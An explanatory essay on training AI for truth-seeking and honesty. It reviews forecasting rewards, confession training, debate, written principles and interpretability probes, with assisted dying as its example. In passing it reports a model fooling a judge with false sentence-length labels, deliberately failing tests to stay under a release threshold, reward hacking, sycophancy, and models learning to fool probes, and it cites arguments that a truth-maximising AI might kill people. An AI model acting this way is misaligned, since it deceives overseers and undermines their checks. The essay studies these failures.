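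Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient means of producing truths. They think a superintelligent AI that cared about truth above all else would therefore have better uses for the resources people need, and would kill us. Their objection goes further than Alexander's because it applies even if the AI finds people fascinating. It is most convincing for an AI with one overriding goal and the power to pursue it without limit. An AI that also cared about people might accept the inefficiency, but then its care for people would be protecting us, rather than its interest in truth.

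### Whether training could produce curiosity

These objections apply even if Musk's AI really is curious. Alexander doubts that developers could reliably build such an AI, because the behaviour they reward would fit many different goals. Suppose an AI explores lost cities and distant moons and passes every test of curiosity. It might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and it could do best by emptying the solar system so that there was nothing left to know. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist and see no reason to let people have children. If it was drawn to complexity, it might prefer random noise to people, because noise is harder to predict.

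Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that training an AI to seek truth doesn't make it care about truth in a way that would last once it became far more capable.

Part of Musk's case for curiosity was that a programmed morality can flip into its opposite. Alexander replied that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against praising Hitler, and it became anti-Nazi rather than flipping. The later experiments on how misconduct spreads give Musk's worry some support. But if goals can flip, so can curiosity, and the result might be an AI that preferred rocks to people.

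Musk told Patel that understanding the universe was the best goal he could think of for an AI. Alexander's alternative is to build AI that puts following orders first. Its owner could tell it to be curious, and tell it to stop if it started experimenting on people, whereas an AI built to be curious above all might not obey. Musk thinks this won't work for long, because he doesn't expect humans to control something vastly more intelligent than they are. If he is right, an AI's values matter even more, and developers would have to train it directly to care about people.

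## Training for honesty where answers cannot be checked

Developers can train a model to be honest about some things without knowing whether its conclusion is right. No experiment can settle whether a country should legalise assisted dying. But suppose a chatbot argues against legalisation when the user mentions going to church and for it when the user doesn't, and both times says it weighed only the evidence on safeguards. Anyone who compares the two conversations can see that this explanation is misleading, even without knowing whether assisted dying should be legal.

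A grader can also notice that a model has hidden its doubts or left out a study it read. But rewarding the right conclusion requires somebody to know what it is, so a model could learn to be completely candid about its reasons and uncertainty and still be wrong about assisted dying.

Researchers and companies have five main ways to encourage honesty on such questions:

| Method | What earns reward | Who or what judges | Main risk on politics and values |
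|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | probabilities that fit later events | the events | it covers only the predictable parts |
| Confessions | an accurate report of the model's own faults | another model | the report leaves out motives, or admits to things that aren't true |
| Argument and debate | the more convincing case | the model itself, another model or a person | the judge's tastes decide |
| Written principles | answers that fit the developer's document | usually another model | the developer's politics get in |
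| Internal activity | answers that match what the model seems to believe | a probe or similar tool | the tool is wrong, or the model learns to fool it |

### Forecasts

The Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, gives a model a reason to state the probability it really believes. Suppose it believes that an event has probability q but announces p. Its expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

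The last term doesn't depend on p, and the one before it is zero only when p = q. A model that is 70% sure has an expected loss of 0.21 if it reports 70%, 0.25 if it reports 50% and 0.30 if it reports 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". Some sensible-looking rules don't have it. If the loss were the gap itself instead of its square, the same model's expected loss would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so training would teach it to exaggerate its confidence.

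In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about politics, economics, sport and other news. (Philip Tetlock, who scored the political experts, was on the team.) The model saw only articles from before a cutoff date, and its reward depended on what happened later. Training with the Brier score improved the model's Brier score on 965 new questions from 0.186 to 0.165. A forecaster who gave every event a 28.5% chance, the share that happened, would have scored 0.204. The model's calibration error fell by about half, from 0.110 to 0.057.

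The choice of scoring rule mattered more than the theory suggests. Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, reduced the calibration error to 0.043, while one that mainly counts mistakes near 50% reduced it only to 0.095. Honesty is the best strategy under all three, but a model may not learn it with limited training. Most of these results come from a single run.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested whether good calibration carries over to other subjects. They used language models to turn news articles into about 52,000 questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, and trained a small model to answer them and state its confidence. When they rewarded only right answers, the model's confidence was so unreliable that it would have scored better by always reporting zero confidence.

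When Chandak and colleagues rewarded only the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. In their version of the score, a guess with a chance c of being right earns c² on average, so a 10% guess earns just 0.01. They then added one point for a right answer, which raised the average for that guess to 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4%. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes another solution, training the model's reasoning and its statements of confidence separately, because the two goals can conflict.

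After forecast training, the model was also better calibrated on short factual questions, graduate-level science and a general academic exam. This is good evidence for premise 3 (carry-over), from a method close to Musk's idea of reality as the verifier. But all three tests have answer keys, so they don't show whether the model would report its uncertainty honestly on a moral question. The model's forecasts for events up to 2028 also contradicted one another less.

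*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that a model may already have read how past events turned out. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids this by having the model forecast events that haven't happened yet and rewarding it once the outcomes are known. Developers must also decide how to score a model that doesn't give a probability, which matters for politics because chatbots often decline political questions. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes two options, which are to give the worst possible score or to treat the missing forecast as 50%.

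Opponents of assisted dying often argue that a narrow law will widen. A model can forecast whether parliament will extend the law beyond the terminally ill within five years, and the forecast can eventually be scored against what happens. This feedback is slower than for the questions Turtel and colleagues used, which resolved within 90 days, and nobody can score the forecast if the law never passes. Even if the probability of an extension is 30%, someone still has to judge whether the risk is worth taking, and this training doesn't reward a model for judging that well or for explaining its judgment.

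### Confessions

Training usually gives a model that has cheated an incentive to hide it, because admitting it would lower the model's reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove this incentive, which the company tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model writes a report on which instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and where it was unsure. Another model scores the report only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for its answer and get more by admitting that it cheated.

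In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke a rule and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to admit must be higher. For example, if it broke a rule in 20% of cases, it would have failed to admit 22% of its violations.

The most encouraging result was that a model's confessions became more accurate even though the judge that scored both its answers and its confessions was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of 12 and 18 words in turn, and it learned to put "(12)" after a sentence of some other length. This fooled the judge more and more often as training went on, but the model came to admit nearly all its failures in its confessions.

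*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that cheats on a task may still confess honestly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem and a 50% chance of fooling the judge. Cheating then has a higher expected reward than trying to solve it. When the model is asked to confess afterwards, a lie would also have a 50% chance of working, but an admission that shows exactly how the model cheated is easy to verify. If the judge would accept that admission more than half the time, confessing honestly has a higher expected reward than lying.

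Training made the model more likely to admit that its bad behaviour had broken an instruction, but its confessions seemed to get worse on one test. In that test, the model learns that its developers won't release it if it scores above 50%, which gives it a reason to fail on purpose. It often admitted submitting wrong answers without saying that it wanted to stay under the limit. Those confessions were honest about the action but left out the reason, which is often what people most need to know on a political question. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model might confess only to the things people think to ask about.

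Some confessions are false. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, Llama-3.3-70B confessed to habits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. OpenAI's judge has no ground truth about what the model did, so if it accepted admissions too readily, training could produce more false ones.

Still, rewarding admissions seems better than leaving them to chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took a small model that had learned to report its failures and trained it 20 separate times on the same kind of arithmetic puzzle, rewarding only correct solutions. The 20 versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted varied more widely, from 26% to 90%. Even a change in how the computer rounded its sums could make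 a large difference. The researchers reduced this variation by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on puzzles it failed, though the small models then solved fewer puzzles. This is further evidence against premise 2 (that training against reality instils a disposition to seek truth), because the same reward for right answers produced models that differed widely in how often they admitted failure.

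After a model answers the question about assisted dying, a developer could ask it to report whether it left out evidence or softened its answer for a grieving user. The judge could spot an omission by comparing the answer with the sources the model read, but it would have more trouble checking the model's motive. If the model gave too much weight to personal choice, it would have broken no instruction, so it would have nothing to report.

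### Judging arguments

If nobody can check a moral conclusion, developers might reward the argument for it instead. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with a small model, Gemma-4 4B. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels such as *Les Misérables* and used a logic program to confirm that nobody could fulfil both conflicting duties. The model wrote eight answers to each dilemma from an assigned standpoint, such as utilitarianism. It then compared every pair of answers and earned more reward for those it judged to be better argued.

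The model was a reasonable judge of arguments. On pairs written by people, it agreed with human ratings 78.5% of the time when it gave a consistent verdict. But training on its judgements had mixed effects:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Avoids giving direct advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
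| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive but no better at judging moral questions. It used "must" and "should" more often, and gave fewer reasons beginning with "because". De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict takes the easiest premise, which is the one in the user's question. If so, it would argue firmly for assisted dying when asked how to end the cruelty of making people suffer, and firmly against it when asked how to stop doctors killing patients, and might argue well in both cases. The experiment used one small model, but the same pattern appeared in all three versions of the training.

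Models also change their answers to moral questions easily when users push back. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine older models, including GPT-4o, that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. On factual questions, this corrected 40% of the wrong answers and made 32% of the right ones wrong. On moral questions, both figures were 37%. But the models had initially chosen the "right" moral answer only half the time, no better than guessing between two options. They may have had no firm views, or the answer key may have been a poor measure of their views.

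### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, so that honest debaters win and training makes models more honest.

Debate can help people judge politically charged facts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those who began with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64% to 71% after a debate, but fell from 63% to 56% after a single AI argued for one answer. People who began as sceptics became more accurate in both cases.

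In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about science and technology. The share of human judges who chose the right answer rose from 41% to 58%, while a single AI adviser made no clear difference. Accuracy also rose from 51% to 58% on related questions that the debate hadn't covered, but this increase could easily be due to chance.

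Language models were less reliable judges than people. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. When copies of the same model discussed the answer as a jury, those in the minority changed their view more often when it was correct than when it was mistaken. The reliability of AI judges matters because companies would want to use them for most training, since people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues cite one recent study in which debate training reduced reward hacking and another in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

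Moral questions are harder, as an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers shows. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, used 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. These had no answer key, so nobody could say whether the right side won. The researchers described to each model a judge likely to disagree with it, then let the model choose which side to argue. Models tended to choose the judge's side over their own, which is sycophancy. The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, as supporters of debate would hope, but another AI rated their arguments against their own beliefs as better written.

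A debater can also mislead people without saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that a judge may reach the correct verdict and still form a slanted impression, because the debaters choose which true evidence to present and how to frame it. In a debate on assisted dying, a model might correctly say that abuse is rare but spend nearly all its time on one terrible case.

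Debate could help settle what happened in places that legalised assisted dying. But if developers rewarded models for winning the argument over whether to legalise it, what the models learned would depend on the judges' values. Judges from a devout town and judges from a secular city could produce very different models, even if every judge was careful and fair.

### Written principles

Developers can also write down how a model should handle contested questions and reward answers that comply. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to follow the evidence wherever it leads and to examine convenient conclusions at least as hard as inconvenient ones. Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes, with suitable confidence, and should not tell lies, even white lies. On political questions where informed people disagree because their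 values differ or the evidence is unclear, Claude should normally present the positions fairly and keep its own opinion to itself. Anthropic adds that this doesn't excuse false balance, and that Claude should state clear facts plainly even when some people won't like them.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* names five values. One is honesty and transparency, and another is human agency. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which means that a model should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets, and should usually treat their instructions as the clearest sign of what that is. In versions from 2025, OpenAI also told its models to have no agenda of their own, take an objective point of view and be willing to present any position on the spectrum of opinion.

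Anthropic makes truth-seeking part of the character it wants Claude to have, which is close to what Musk says he wants from Grok. OpenAI starts with what people want and asks the model to serve that honestly. The difference might matter if a user wanted only reassurance about a decision. For a neutral question about assisted dying, both approaches should lead to much the same answer, which would accurately describe what has happened under existing laws and fairly state each side's case.

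Such an answer is weak evidence of what the model would do if it had to decide. A model that doesn't state an opinion can't contradict it, so a test for contradictions would miss a hidden bias. Someone must also decide which questions are still open. Whether legal assisted dying puts pressure on disabled people is partly a question of fact, and a grader who thought the evidence was clear would reward a different answer from one who didn't. Gaebler and colleagues changed models' political lean just by reweighting criteria drawn from Anthropic's principles, so writing fair principles doesn't guarantee that a model will be fair.

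Training a model on descriptions of good behaviour may not be enough to make it behave well. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 invented documents about AIs that behaved well and another on documents about AIs that behaved badly. This affected how the copies answered multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, but made little consistent difference to how they behaved in realistic conversations and tasks. On a test of concern for people's well-being, the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better. The documents were stories rather than principles, and OpenAI thinks other kinds might work better. By contrast, Jagadeesh and colleagues got broad improvements when they rewarded a model for meeting written standards, so rewarding good behaviour may matter more than training on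 documents about it.

### Internal activity

Anthropic has worked a good deal on tools that might reveal what a model believes. Jack Lindsey described their limits in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026. The company's researchers have found it hard to explain fully how a model works, and will now favour safety research that could be useful within 18 months. They are having more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on this in its live systems. But the team doesn't yet think such tools are reliable enough to be the main protection against a misbehaving model.

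In a conversation about an assisted dying law, a tool of this kind might reveal that a model had registered the user's religion before choosing its arguments, or that it was denying a claim about safeguards it believed to be true. Either finding would be valuable evidence of dishonesty, but it would not show whether the law was a good idea, because the tool can at best reveal what the model believes.

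Developers would be wise to reserve at least one such tool for testing, so that the model can't learn to fool it during training. They can also check the tool without knowing the right answer about assisted dying. If it indicates that the user's churchgoing changed the model's answer, they can delete the mention of church and ask again many times. If the answers stay the same, the tool was probably wrong.
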